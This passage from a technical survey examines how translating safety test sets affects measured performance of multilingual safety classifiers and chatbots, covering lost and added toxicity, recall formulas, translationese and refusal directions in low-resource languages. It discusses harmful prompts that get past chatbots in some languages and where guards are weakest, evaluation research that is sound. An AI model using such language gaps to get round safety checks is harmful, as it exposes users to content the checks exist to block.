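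Native speakers then checked every flagged sentence in eight sets of translations. Almost all the flags in French and Spanish were correct, but 59.2% were false in Simplified Chinese and 35.8% in Western Persian, because the listed words also have innocent meanings. Where the toxicity was real, the model had either mistranslated a particular word, as when "gangly" became a vulgar insult in Catalan, or produced an obscenity that matched nothing in the English. Across languages, added toxicity had almost no correlation with general translation quality (−0.06), so choosing a translation system with a good overall quality score does not protect against this error.

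In 2024, the Aya model's developers translated English prompts chosen as non-toxic and scored them with Perspective API. *Aya Model* reports that about 5% more of the prompts scored as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in English, where 0.3% did. Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective API scored German tweets higher than their English translations, and that random tweets from German-speaking countries had a median toxicity of 0.075, against 0.023 for tweets from other European countries. The classifier alone could therefore have produced the German increase. Nogara and colleagues report no results for Hindi, Korean or Portuguese, so a similar offset may or may not explain the increases in those languages.

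The newest figures are much lower. Alastruey and colleagues corrected for such language offsets in their 2026 study of four translation systems and 207 languages, and flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations in every configuration. They flagged 0.25% to 1.10% of translations into English and 0.04% to 0.07% of translations out of English, which is the direction most test developers use.

These rates come from BOUQuET's neutral sentences, and Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that such text may rarely trigger the error. A safety test needs harmless items that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about medication or a joke between friends. On those items, the rate could be closer to the few percent seen with HolisticBias in the worst-affected languages.

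None of this work measures toxicity lost in translation, which matters more than added toxicity when the test data is meant to be harmful. Costa-jussà and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their definition, and Alastruey and colleagues flag only increases.

### How much lost harm could lower recall

The best-known error rates for translated safety data come from *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a safety test with 45,000 items in 12 languages. The team translated and adapted part of the set from English in three stages. First, Google Translate or a language model translated the items. A language model then estimated the quality of each translation, considering whether it preserved the harmful intent and suited the local culture. If the estimate was too low, a language model rewrote the text. Finally, human annotators reviewed and refined the results.

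The team tested the procedure on 500 items sampled from the Bengali and Malay versions. Language-model translation alone had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. After the full procedure, human inspectors found errors in 12% of the Bengali items and 3% of the Malay items.

A simple formula shows what such rates could do to a classifier's score. Let r be the classifier's recall on correctly translated harmful text, f the share of harmless text that it flags, and e the share of harmful items whose harm the translation destroyed. The classifier flags the intact items at rate r and the ruined ones at rate f, so

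observed recall = (1 − e)r + e·f

Take a classifier with r = 0.85 and f = 0.05, and suppose that every error Ning and colleagues counted destroyed the harm:

| Text | Error rate e | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali, plain translation | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Malay, plain translation | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Bengali, after refinement | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Malay, after refinement | 0.03 | 0.83 |

In the first row, the classifier appears to miss nearly three quarters of harmful Bengali text but actually misses 15%. Ruined items lower measured recall by e(r − f), so here each percentage point of ruined items lowers it by 0.8 points.

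These are worst cases, and the first two are probably far from the truth. Ning and colleagues don't define an error as a loss of harmful meaning. Their procedure also aims for local references and natural phrasing, so they may have counted a faithful but foreign-sounding sentence as an error. If only a quarter of the errors in plain translation removed the harmful meaning, observed recall would be 0.71 in Bengali and 0.78 in Malay. In Bengali, that would still add 14 points to the language gap, which is a serious distortion.

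The formula also assumes that the classifier flags ruined items at the same rate as other harmless text. Many ruined items keep alarming words, and a classifier that reacts to those words will flag more than 5% of them. If it flags 30%, the worst case for Bengali rises from 0.28 to 0.46. Testers should therefore measure f on harmless text that resembles the harmful items.

Someone who knows e can also work back from the observed recall to the recall on the intact items, using r = (observed recall − e·f) / (1 − e). If most of the prompts the translator ruined were full of slang, and the classifier does poorly on slang, r will be too high for the set as a whole.

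Translation errors can also change the false positive rate. If translation makes a share a of the harmless items harmful, the observed rate is (1 − a)f + a·r. With the values above, it rises from 5% to 5.8% at a = 0.01, and to 9% at a = 0.05, which is about the highest rate in the HolisticBias study. On the current evidence, the larger problem is harmful text becoming harmless in languages that are translated poorly.

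MultiJail shows how accurate careful human translation can be. Native speakers rated 945 of its prompts for Zhang and colleagues. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so 11% were flawed. Their instructions reserved the two lowest grades for translations that change or obscure the meaning, and a translation normally qualified for the middle grade only if its harmful intent was still recognizable. If none of the 40 worst prompts were still harmful, e would be about 0.04 and the classifier in the example would lose 3.4 points of recall.

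### An attempt to isolate the effect of translation quality

Zhang and colleagues asked whether translation quality explains why some prompts get past chatbots in some languages but not in others. They gave MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages to 16 chatbots at various randomness settings, making 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, for about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether the responses were safe.

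They analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam board can use it to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the chatbots are the students, and a safe response counts as a right answer. Without subscripts, the model is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is the mathematical constant, not the error rate, converts any number into a probability. The first bracket describes the chatbot and the second describes the prompt.

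| Term | Varies by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Chatbot | General tendency to respond safely |
| δ | Chatbot and language | How much safer or less safe this chatbot is in this language |
| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Language | Extra difficulty of the language for all chatbots and prompts |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, after all the other terms |
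| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0. The probability of a safe response in English is then σ(2), or 88%. In a language with γ = 0.3, it falls to 85%. If one prompt also has τ = 2 in that language, the probability for that prompt alone falls to 43%.

Many combinations of γ and τ could fit the data equally well, because raising the difficulty of a whole language has the same effect as raising it separately for every prompt in that language. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by choosing 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and holding τ close to zero for them. They also assumed that most other values of τ are small.

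Translation quality was only weakly correlated with τ. The correlation was about −0.10 for automatic quality scores, which therefore explain about 1% of the variation in τ, and −0.01 for native speakers' ratings. However, six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme τ values, compared with about two expected by chance. The Bengali car prompt had a τ of 8.2, one of the highest in the study.

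In the published figures, the 40 prompts with poor or unintelligible translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the well-translated ones. But the six severe cases account for almost all of the 40 prompts' total τ. The other 34 average about 0.08, slightly less than the good translations, so most bad translations made no difference to the chatbots.

Even for those six, mistranslation may not be the whole explanation. The Thai version of the car prompt had a τ of 7.9, almost as high as the Bengali one, but it isn't on the list of severe mistranslations. The Thai speaker may have noticed a milder loss of meaning, since the instructions allowed the middle grade for a version that only mentions starting the car. It's also possible that the English slang is an unusually strong signal for chatbots.

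Translation errors may account for more than 1% of a classifier's language gap. The study measured chatbot responses, and a chatbot that gives a harmless answer to a mistranslated question may still get a safe verdict from the judge. In a classifier test, a correct "safe" verdict on a prompt that has lost its harm in translation always counts as a miss. The 1% also covers only differences between prompts in the same language. If translation into Javanese is worse for all prompts, the model includes the effect in γ, the difficulty of Javanese, and that is the part that distorts a language gap.

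Zhang and colleagues argue that translation artefacts are unlikely to explain their findings. Their first reason is that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all the Grok and DeepSeek ones. If translated prompts were harder because they look unfamiliar, the other languages should have been less safe. This is a good answer to the claim that translation always makes prompts harder. But translation can also make a prompt milder or weaken a trick that depends on English phrasing, and then English would look least safe, as it did for those 22 configurations.

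The second, weaker reason is that all the chatbots were given the same translations, so the translations alone can't explain why some model families behave differently from others. But families can respond differently to the same awkward sentence. A chatbot with good Swahili may respond to the intended meaning of a garbled request, while another responds to its literal wording.

They also cite the 1% figure, which shows that variation in rated quality has little effect on τ. It doesn't show what would happen if native speakers had written the prompts, because even a translation with a perfect rating can have English-like wording, which may make it too easy for classifiers.

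Zhang and colleagues' best evidence is that English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety. They describe XSafety as English-authored, but most of its English prompts are translations from Chinese. That mistake helps their case, because the advantage of original English wording can't explain the result on prompts that were translated into English. The study therefore makes it unlikely that translation artefacts alone produced the reversal, but it does not show how much they changed the size of any gap.

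### Automatic quality scores and UbuntuGuard's cut-off

A tester can start with quick automatic checks of the translated set. Language identification software finds items in the wrong language, and a search for leftover English words finds partly translated ones. A classifier trained to recognize refusals, such as the one used in *Translate, then Detect*, finds items that contain a refusal instead of a translation.

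Automatic quality scores are less dependable. Some are calculated by comparing numerical representations of the source and the translation, while others come from models trained on human ratings or from a language model told to mark errors. Zhang and colleagues compared four automatic scores with the native speakers' ratings and found average correlations of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With correlations this weak, the scores can help decide which items a speaker should read first, but they cannot establish that a test set is well translated.

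Abdullahi and colleagues filtered UbuntuGuard by translation quality. A language model scored the translated policies and dialogues in 3,572 test pairs across 11 languages. To choose a cut-off, the team compared the scores with the judgments of their four volunteers, who spoke Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa. Translations that scored about 70% or higher seemed to preserve meaning reliably, so the team discarded every pair whose policy or dialogue scored below that level, about a third of the total.

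All the Swahili, Akan and Ewe pairs were kept, but only 98 of the 388 Igbo pairs were. The problems were mainly in the policies. Dialogues averaged above 92% in each of the ten remaining languages, while the average for policies was as low as 43% in Igbo.

Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, was excluded. Its dialogues averaged 0.38% and its policies 0%. The stated rule was to exclude any language whose average for policies or dialogues fell below 70%, but Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Xhosa and Yoruba were kept despite policy averages below 70%. In practice, the filter on individual pairs determined what was kept, and Tumbuka was the only language with almost no pairs that passed.

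Scores that close to zero suggest a systematic failure, perhaps output in the wrong language or a scoring model that cannot process Tumbuka. No Tumbuka speaker checked which it was. Bad translations that receive high scores are harder to notice. Ewe had some of the highest scores, at 97% for dialogues and 95% for policies, but the guards misclassified Ewe dialogues more often than those in any other language. The translations may be excellent and the guards poor at Ewe, or the scoring model may be too weak in Ewe to detect the errors. No Ewe speaker took part in the calibration. Abdullahi and colleagues acknowledge that a single cut-off may not suit all language families.

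Long sentences and slang are harder to translate, so a quality filter is also likely to remove more of them and make the test easier. Testers should remove the English version of every translated text they filter out, and report how many texts they removed in each language.

### Back-translation

Testers who don't know the language often translate the text back into English and compare it with the original. CultureGuard used this method to check its labels. The comparison catches obvious errors, such as a missing sentence or a request whose topic has changed.

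Back-translation misses errors that the second translation reverses. If the software translates an English idiom word for word, the result may mean nothing to a native speaker, but a second word-for-word translation restores the idiom. An English word left in the text also comes back unchanged. The second translation can also hide problems with tone by making a stiff or overly polite sentence sound normal again.

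The translation back into English is often better than the translation out of it, and this hides more errors. Alastruey and colleagues found that many models can interpret poorly supported languages but cannot write them reliably. Such a model may produce garbled text and still translate it back into clean English. Back-translation can also introduce errors. All four of their systems added toxicity more often when translating into English than out of it, so an insult in the back-translation may be absent from the text that the classifier will see.

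A good back-translation is therefore weak evidence that an item is sound, and a bad one is a reason to ask a speaker.

### Relabelling the translated text

The only direct way to measure e is to have native speakers label the translations. They should see only the translation, because a reader who knows the English original can easily supply a meaning that the translation has lost. PolyGuard's reviewers, by contrast, saw both versions.

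For the recall formula, the tester needs to know whether a speaker of the language who reads only the translation would call it harmful. Ratings of translation quality help an editor find bad sentences, but they don't measure this. Zhang and colleagues, for example, told their raters to ignore how harmful the content was and to mark down an overly formal translation of a casual prompt.

A label can change because of a translation error, because the reader applies a different local standard, or because the English label was already doubtful. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate MultiJail's English prompts by their wording alone, it judged 45 of the 315 to be benign or open to a benign reading. A second group should relabel the English items in the same way, and the readers of the translation should give a reason for each "safe" verdict. An item counts towards e if the English version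 is harmful and the translation has lost that meaning. If the meaning is intact but local readers don't consider it harmful, the difference belongs to the label part of N − T.

Several people should read each item, since safety judgments vary between individuals. The sample also has to be large enough. If a speaker checks 25 harmful items and finds that all of them are still harmful in translation, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. That would lower the recall of the classifier in the example above by 9 points. If 15 items in a sample of 300 are no longer harmful, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of about 2.5 points either way.

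With the new labels, the tester can calculate recall on the translations twice, once for all the items that were harmful in English and once for only those still harmful in translation, and then do the same for the matching English items. The change in the recall gap between the two languages is an estimate of how much of the gap came from translations that lost their harmful meaning. Speakers of the language can then repair those translations, which is better than deleting them because the test keeps the slang and idiom that caused the errors.

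## Measuring the effect of English-like wording

A translation can be free of errors and still sound translated, and an editor who looks only for mistakes will leave such wording alone. Most translation errors make the language gap look too large, but English-like wording probably makes it look too small, because harmful text worded this way is easier to recognize. Several studies of general language tasks suggest this effect, but there is little evidence on harmful text.

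### What translationese looks like

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trace the idea of translationese to a 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. A harmless example in Spanish shows its main traits:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| English | I'm fed up. My brother called and he's late again. |
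| Close translation | Yo estoy cansado porque mi hermano llamó y él llega tarde otra vez. |
| What someone in Madrid might write | Estoy hasta las narices. Ha llamado mi hermano y otra vez llega tarde. |

The close translation uses the plain word for "tired" where the native version has an idiom (literally "up to the noses"), a change linguists call simplification. It also adds "porque" ("because"), which states a connection that the English only implies. This is called explicitation. The pronouns "yo" and "él", which Spanish speakers usually drop, and the word order of "mi hermano llamó" are interference from English. Interference can also turn "at the end of the day", meaning "all things considered", into "al final del día", which many Spanish speakers would take to mean the evening.

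Translators also tend to replace slang, misspellings and broken sentences with standard language. This may matter most for harmful text, since people rarely write threats and insults in standard language.

Valentini and colleagues cite earlier work that found translationese in machine translations even after people had reviewed and edited them, so the post-edited translations in SEA-SafeguardBench and AfriGuard probably still contain some.

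### Why it may be easier to classify

A language model converts each text into lists of numbers called an internal representation, and a classifier built on the model learns which representations go with a harmful label. If most of the labelled examples are in English, the classifier learns what harmful text looks like mostly from English. A multilingual model represents a Spanish sentence similarly, but not identically, to its English equivalent. The two representations are probably closer when the Spanish copies English structure and uses common words. The classifier would then recognize a close translation more reliably than a natively written sentence with the same meaning.

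The closest evidence comes from language models that judge text quality. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 items in each of 30 languages from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. For each item, GPT-4o chose between a human-written text and a version machine-translated into another language and back. The team asked twice, swapping the order, and counted only consistent choices. GPT-4o's bias towards the machine-translated version was small in languages with plenty of training data and much stronger in languages with little.

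To find what the winning texts had in common, the team measured how close each text's internal representation was to the English average, and how predictable its words were to a model given the English translation. The machine version won more often when it was closer to English than the human version was, and when it was more predictable. These correlations don't prove that closeness to English caused the preference.

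Judging quality is also a different task from detecting harm. Belebele's human-written texts in languages other than English are translations, so the study compared two kinds of translated text. Native writing is probably further from English than either, but the study did not measure it.

### Detecting translationese

Researchers usually detect translationese by training a simple classifier on passages labeled as original or translated. They give it surface features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the frequency of function words (grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "also"), so that it learns wording instead of topics. In earlier work that Valentini and colleagues summarize, classifiers using average sentence length alone identified translations with 65% accuracy. Classifiers using function-word frequencies reached 96%, and those using short patterns of function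 words and parts of speech came close to 100%.

Classifiers trained to tell translations from originals were more than 99% accurate on European Parliament speeches in German, Spanish, Greek and English. A fifth, trained on Wikipedia text in Pashto, reached 87.5%. In German, frequent use of "auch" ("also") was the strongest sign of an original, while "äußerst" ("extremely") pointed to a translation. Both words read naturally in a single sentence, so the classifier needs many sentences, and the parliamentary passages were about 2,000 words or word pieces long. A typical safety prompt is only one or two sentences, so this method can be used to assess a whole test set but not a single prompt.

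A yes-or-no verdict also hides differences of degree. A translator may produce an idiomatic sentence, and a native speaker may write a stiff one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, therefore score each translation on a continuous scale. They had language models translate English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically. They then trained one copy of a small language model on the literal versions and another on the idiomatic ones. For an English source x and a translation y, the index is

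T-index(y | x) = log P_literal(y | x) − log P_idiomatic(y | x)

Each P is the probability one of the two models assigns to the translation. If the log probabilities are −40 under the literal model and −46 under the idiomatic one, the index is 6 and the translation counts as more literal than idiomatic. A rare name or an unusual topic makes the text less probable under both models, so its effect should largely cancel out.

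After training on translations of a single Dickens novel, the index separated literal from idiomatic Chinese with more than 90% accuracy, even in other genres and in another model's translations. Accuracy fell to 79% in German and 82% in French, neither of which was in its training data.

Ordinary translations were harder, because their wording differs less. The index correlated at 0.42 with average human ratings of how translated a text sounded. When five annotators all agreed on which of two translations sounded more translated, the index matched their choice in 85% of cases. However, the annotators often disagreed with one another, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.29.

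The index correlated only weakly with standard measures of translation quality, so a test set can score well on quality and still be full of English-like wording. Liu and colleagues designed the index to compare translations of the same source. A tester could use it to check whether post-editing made a set more natural, or which of two translation systems produces more English-like wording. To use it on native text, which has no source, the tester would first have to translate that text into English.

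### Text composed directly by language models

A tester who wants to avoid translationese might ask a language model to write prompts directly in the target language. To test whether this works, Valentini and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 the opening sentence of a parliamentary speech and asked for a continuation in the same language. Their classifiers then labelled each continuation as original or translated.

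The classifiers labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated, although none were translations. The Spanish figures were similar, at 56.6% and 34.7%. When the same two models translated human-written speeches and articles, the classifiers labelled 78% to 100% of the results as translated, depending on the language. Text that these models compose in German or Spanish therefore lies between native writing and translation.

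Some of this could be a general style of language models, because the classifier also labelled some of their English texts as translated, though fewer than in German or Spanish. On a smaller, more carefully filtered set of speeches, it found almost no translationese in their English, and the German rate was 18 to 26 points higher.

The effect was weaker in Greek and Pashto, even though the models have seen much less text in those languages. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the training data for German and Spanish may contain more translations from English. If so, translationese is not necessarily worst in the languages with the fewest resources. The Pashto result is less certain than the others because the Pashto classifier was less accurate, and some of the Wikipedia articles it was trained to treat as originals may have been translations.

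Native readers missed much of what the classifiers found. A German speaker who judged single sentences thought none of Gemini's were translated. The models avoid odd words such as "äußerst", but they use common ones such as "auch" about as often as translators do. The reading test was small, with 60 sentences per language across all text types, and the readers were members of the research team.

The study implies that queries written by a language model, such as the starting queries for XL-SafetyBench, can't replace native text in a study of wording. The native speakers who chose among those queries had no way to notice that common words were slightly too frequent or too rare. How much translationese the queries contain is unknown, because the study used parliamentary speeches, which differ greatly from chatbot prompts, and two models from around the start of 2025.

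### The origin of the concern

The worry that translation changes test results goes back to *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020), which studied natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often use the shortcut of answering that the first sentence implies the second when the two share many words.

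For XNLI, the standard multilingual test of natural language inference, professionals translated the two sentences of each English pair separately. If both English sentences mention a boy in a car, the Spanish versions may use "niño" and "coche" in one and "chico" and "auto" in the other. The meaning stays the same, but the sentences no longer share those words, so a model that uses shared words as a shortcut gives different answers.

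To find out how much translation mattered, the team collected sentences from Spanish-language websites and had native speakers write three new sentences for each: one that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. Professional translators and translation software each translated the resulting 2,490 pairs into English. A multilingual model trained on English examples got 81.0% right in the original Spanish, 77.5% in the professional translation and 78.5% in the machine translation. The model did better in Spanish than in English, the language of its training examples, because the Spanish was original and the English was translated. Translation made these items harder, whereas English-like wording is expected to make a safety test easier.

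Artetxe and colleagues distinguish this effect from translationese because it comes from translating two related texts inconsistently. Safety tests can have the same problem. A classifier for chatbot replies usually receives the prompt as well, and a harmful reply often repeats the prompt's key words. If the developers translate the prompt and reply separately, some of those repetitions disappear.

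The team also found that training on machine-translated text raised scores on translated tests but brought no clear gain on original ones. This matters for safety classifiers trained on translations.

### Human and language-model translations compared

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (November 2026) compares kinds of translation on a much larger scale. It covers 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. All are open models with 26 to 57 billion parameters. The team tested them in English and 13 other languages on tasks ranging from school knowledge to safety, and recorded who or what had translated each item.

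On items with an English counterpart, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English on average, but the loss depended heavily on the translator:

| Source of the non-English items | Share of items | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 64% | −4.1 | −2.2 |
| Machine translation by the test's developers | 15% | −5.3 | −2.4 |
| New translation by GPT-6 Astra | 21% | −0.6 | −0.7 |

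Changes are in percentage points relative to English, and confidence is the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer. On human translations, confidence fell by about half as much as accuracy, so the models became overconfident. On the new translations, confidence and accuracy fell by similar amounts. A tester who checked a threshold only on translations like these would miss the overconfidence and most of the accuracy loss.

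These averages don't isolate the effect of the translator, because each source covers different tasks and languages. The developers' machine translations probably also contain more mistakes. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) links such mistakes to measurable drops in accuracy. The "human" category also includes some edited machine translation, because annotators edited Google's output for the general prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench. The models lost 1.1 points on that benchmark and 3.5 on MultiJail, which native speakers translated, but the two cover different languages and prompts.

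PolyGuardPrompts already included GPT-4o translations of its harmful requests into eight of the study's languages, including German, French and Spanish. The models lost 4.4 to 7.5 points in those eight. GPT-6 Astra translated the same requests into the remaining five languages, and in four of them (Swahili, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Malay) the models lost only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

The difficulty of the languages cannot explain this pattern. Across the whole study, the models lost 7.3 points in Swahili and 1.7 in German, but on PolyGuardPrompts they lost less in Swahili. The translations are a likelier cause. Language models produced both sets, so the comparison is between an older and a newer machine translator, not between human and machine translation. The older one, GPT-4o, may have made more mistakes or softened more of the prompts. The instructions for the new translations required every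 prompt to stay exactly as harmful as its source. English-like wording could also explain the pattern, but nobody measured it in either set.

Tamil, the fifth language, was the exception, with a loss of 6.8 points. Eight of the 25 models are built on Qwen3.8, which is unusually weak in Tamil, and even an easy translation doesn't help a classifier that has very little ability in the language. These eight lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil over all tasks, while the other models lost 2.9 to 5.7.

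Among the safety tests, accuracy fell most on RTP-LX, a test of toxic text. On its human translations, accuracy was 37 points lower in Swahili and 20 points lower in Thai than in English. English accuracy was only 56.6%, so about a fifth of the Swahili answers were right, no better than guessing among five options. Such a low result suggests a systematic mismatch between the models' answers and the labels, in addition to weaker comprehension. Wording and labelling could both contribute.

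RTP-LX also shows how the choice of translator can change which language appears harder for the models. On safety tasks overall, the models lost 15 points in Swahili and 5 in Tamil, although Tamil was the harder language across the whole study. Humans translated the Swahili toxicity items, while GPT-6 Astra translated the Tamil ones.

### The paired control and its limits

To isolate the effect of the translator, the team had all 25 models answer the same items in English, in the existing human translation, and in a new translation by GPT-6 Astra. They used Belebele in 13 languages and XNLI in 10, with 100 items per language. The table shows accuracy in percent.

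| Items | English | Human translation | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, average | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8 | 83.5 | 92.6 |
| Belebele, German | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| XNLI, average | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2 | 76.8 | 86.2 |
| XNLI, Spanish | 91.2 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

The models did better on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Changing the translator removed about three quarters of the average gap on Belebele and almost 60% of it on XNLI. The effect was largest where the gap was large, and close to zero in German and Spanish.

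*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* concludes that test sets translated by language models understate the gap, plausibly because such translations stay close to the English. That fits the preference for machine-translated text that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found, but the control result has other possible explanations. On XNLI, the human translators worked on each pair's two sentences separately, while GPT-6 Astra translated them together. Its version probably kept more of the shared words, so part of the gain may come from consistency. Some of the human translations may also contain errors that GPT-6 Astra avoided, which would raise the score even if its translations were no closer to English.

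The new translations could have faults of their own. No native speaker reviewed them, and the team did not check whether the XNLI labels were still correct. If the language model made an ambiguous sentence clearer, for example, the item became easier than the original. The instructions asked for natural wording and forbade additions, but the model may not have followed them fully. Running a measure such as the T-index on both versions would show whether the model's wording was closer to English, at least for the languages in which the index works.

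Belebele and XNLI were not designed to contain harmful text. Losing slang in translation can leave a reading-comprehension question intact but remove the insult from a toxic comment. If a language model softens abuse when translating, its translations of harmful text could be harder for a safety classifier, even though its translations of ordinary text are easier. The PolyGuardPrompts result suggests that this did not happen with GPT-6 Astra, but the two translators in that comparison worked on different languages.

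The control also compares translations with each other and includes no native text, so it shows that T in the bias formula depends on the translator but doesn't measure N. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% on human translations and 86% on a language model's translations of the same prompts. If its recall on native text is 78%, both translated tests understate the gap. If it is 83%, the human translation overstates the gap and the language model's translation understates it. The bias may not be the same for every test. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares native and translated tests in seven pairings, and how well the translated test stood in for the native one varied with how much the two overlapped in content and local references.

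### Smaller and less regular effects in Chinese

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, found less consistent effects when they looked for score inflation in Chinese translations of English tests. They compare the score on a translated test with the score on an imagined version of the same items in natural Chinese, and split the difference into two terms:

score on translation − score on natural version = gain from English cues + effect of translation errors

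The effect of errors is normally negative, so the two terms can cancel and leave a difference near zero.

The natural version doesn't exist, so the team tested the effect in several ways. First, they translated Chinese questions back into English and tested three OpenAI models on them. Accuracy was 2.2 points lower than on the original English, which might reflect lost cues or damage from the extra translation. Without one model that often failed to give a readable answer, the drop was 1.5 points and no longer clearly different from zero.

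Next, they compared a translated knowledge test with questions from Chinese exams. The three OpenAI models had nearly the same accuracy on both. Among three Chinese models, DeepSeek's chat model did 7.8 points worse on the translated test and Qwen-Max 12.5 points worse, while GLM-4.5 did 4 points better. The two tests contain different questions, so wording may not explain these differences. But the results are compatible with the idea that a model trained on a lot of native text does better on native wording than on translationese. If so, English-like wording would make the gap look too large for a safety classifier of that kind.

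Only the team's last comparison held the content fixed. A language model rewrote the translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing what they asked or the possible answers. The rewriting changed scores by about 10 points on questions chosen in advance for their strong traces of English, and hardly at all on the others. An average over a whole test can therefore hide a substantial effect on some items. A tester with a limited budget could have native speakers rewrite the most English-sounding items first.

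### Literal and localized prompts inside a chatbot

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question because it uses harmful prompts. Its dataset, LoDNA, contains prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, mostly from an English set of questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer. Native speakers corrected Google Translate's output, and the team calls the result "literal", though it is a post-edited translation. Native speakers then rewrote each prompt with local references and more natural phrasing.

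The team studied the internal states of small chatbots with 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not test a safety classifier. They wanted to see whether a harmful prompt in an African language moves a model's internal state in the same direction as a harmful prompt in English. For each group of prompts, they averaged the internal state at the last token of the prompt. They then subtracted the average for safe English prompts from the average for harmful English prompts to get a vector, r_en, which they call the English refusal direction. They calculated the same difference in each African language, once with the literal prompts (r_lit) and once with the localized ones (r_loc), using safe prompts in that language as the baseline.

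The retained component is the share of the English shift that reappears in the other language:

retained component = (r_en · r_lit) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

The dot multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For localized prompts, r_loc takes the place of r_lit. The drift between the two versions is

drift = r_en · r_lit − r_en · r_loc

A positive drift means that the literal prompts move the model further in the English direction than the localized ones.

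Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. If r_en is (10, 0) and r_lit is (1, 5), the retained component is 10 / 100, or 10%. The literal prompts change the model's state, but mostly in a direction unrelated to the English one. If r_loc is (0.5, 6), the retained component is 5% and the drift is 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points.

The table gives the retained component for literal and then localized prompts, measured in one of the middle layers of each model.

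| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% / 1.9% | −0.6% / −2.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% | 3.7% / 2.4% |
| Llama | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | 5.8% / 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% / 0.5% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.1% / −2.3% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Retention is below 10% everywhere except for Swahili in Llama. It is often negative, meaning that harmful prompts move the model slightly away from the English direction. Literal and localized prompts differ by at most about 3 points, so rewriting the prompts made much less difference than changing the language. If a safety classifier behaved the same way, a good literal translation would be enough to reveal most of its weakness in these languages.

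The literal version has the higher value in 10 of the 12 cases, as one would expect if English-like wording helps. But the sign reverses for Swahili in Llama and for Amharic in Qwen2.5. The Swahili drift in Llama also changes sign between layers, from slightly negative in this one to positive in later ones. Most of the differences are small, and the results have no margins of error.

Word splitting and differences in subject matter could distort these measurements. The models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may affect their internal states before they judge harm. The localized prompts differ from the literal ones in both references and phrasing, so the drift combines the effects of subject matter and wording. The internal states also did not reliably predict behaviour. In Hausa, all three models retained 2 to 3 points less of the English direction with localized prompts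 than with literal ones, yet the average probability of a standard refusal was slightly higher (3.95% compared with 3.57%).

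## Testing classifiers that were trained on translations or translate their input

Some classifiers have an advantage on translated text. A classifier trained on machine translations has already learned from text like the test items. If a system translates each message into English before judging it, a test item first written in English comes back close to the original, while native text has no English original to recover. Both advantages can raise T, the score on translated text, without raising N, the score on native text, in which case a translated test understates the language gap.

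### Training and test text from similar translators

A translation system tends to repeat its choices, including its mistakes. It may, for example, turn several different insults into one formal word. A classifier trained on its output learns these patterns along with the English labels. Suppose the system always translates "drugs" as "medicine", a mistake found in one of MultiJail's Bengali prompts. The training data then labels requests to sell medicine as harmful, and the classifier learns to flag them. If the test contains the same mistake, flagging that item counts as correct. The classifier will also wrongly flag questions about real medicine, but the test may not include any.

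Translation errors reduce recall less when the classifier was trained on the same errors, because it flags more of the items that lost their harm in translation. The loss is e(r − f), where e is the share of harmful items that lost their harm, r is recall on the intact items and f is the share of the items that lost their harm that the classifier flags. With e = 0.12 and r = 0.85, the loss is 9.6 points if f is 0.05, but 3 points if training has raised f to 0.60.

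PolyGuard, CultureGuard and CREST all learned mainly from translations:

| Guard | Training text | Translator | Developers' own translated tests | Translator of the tests |
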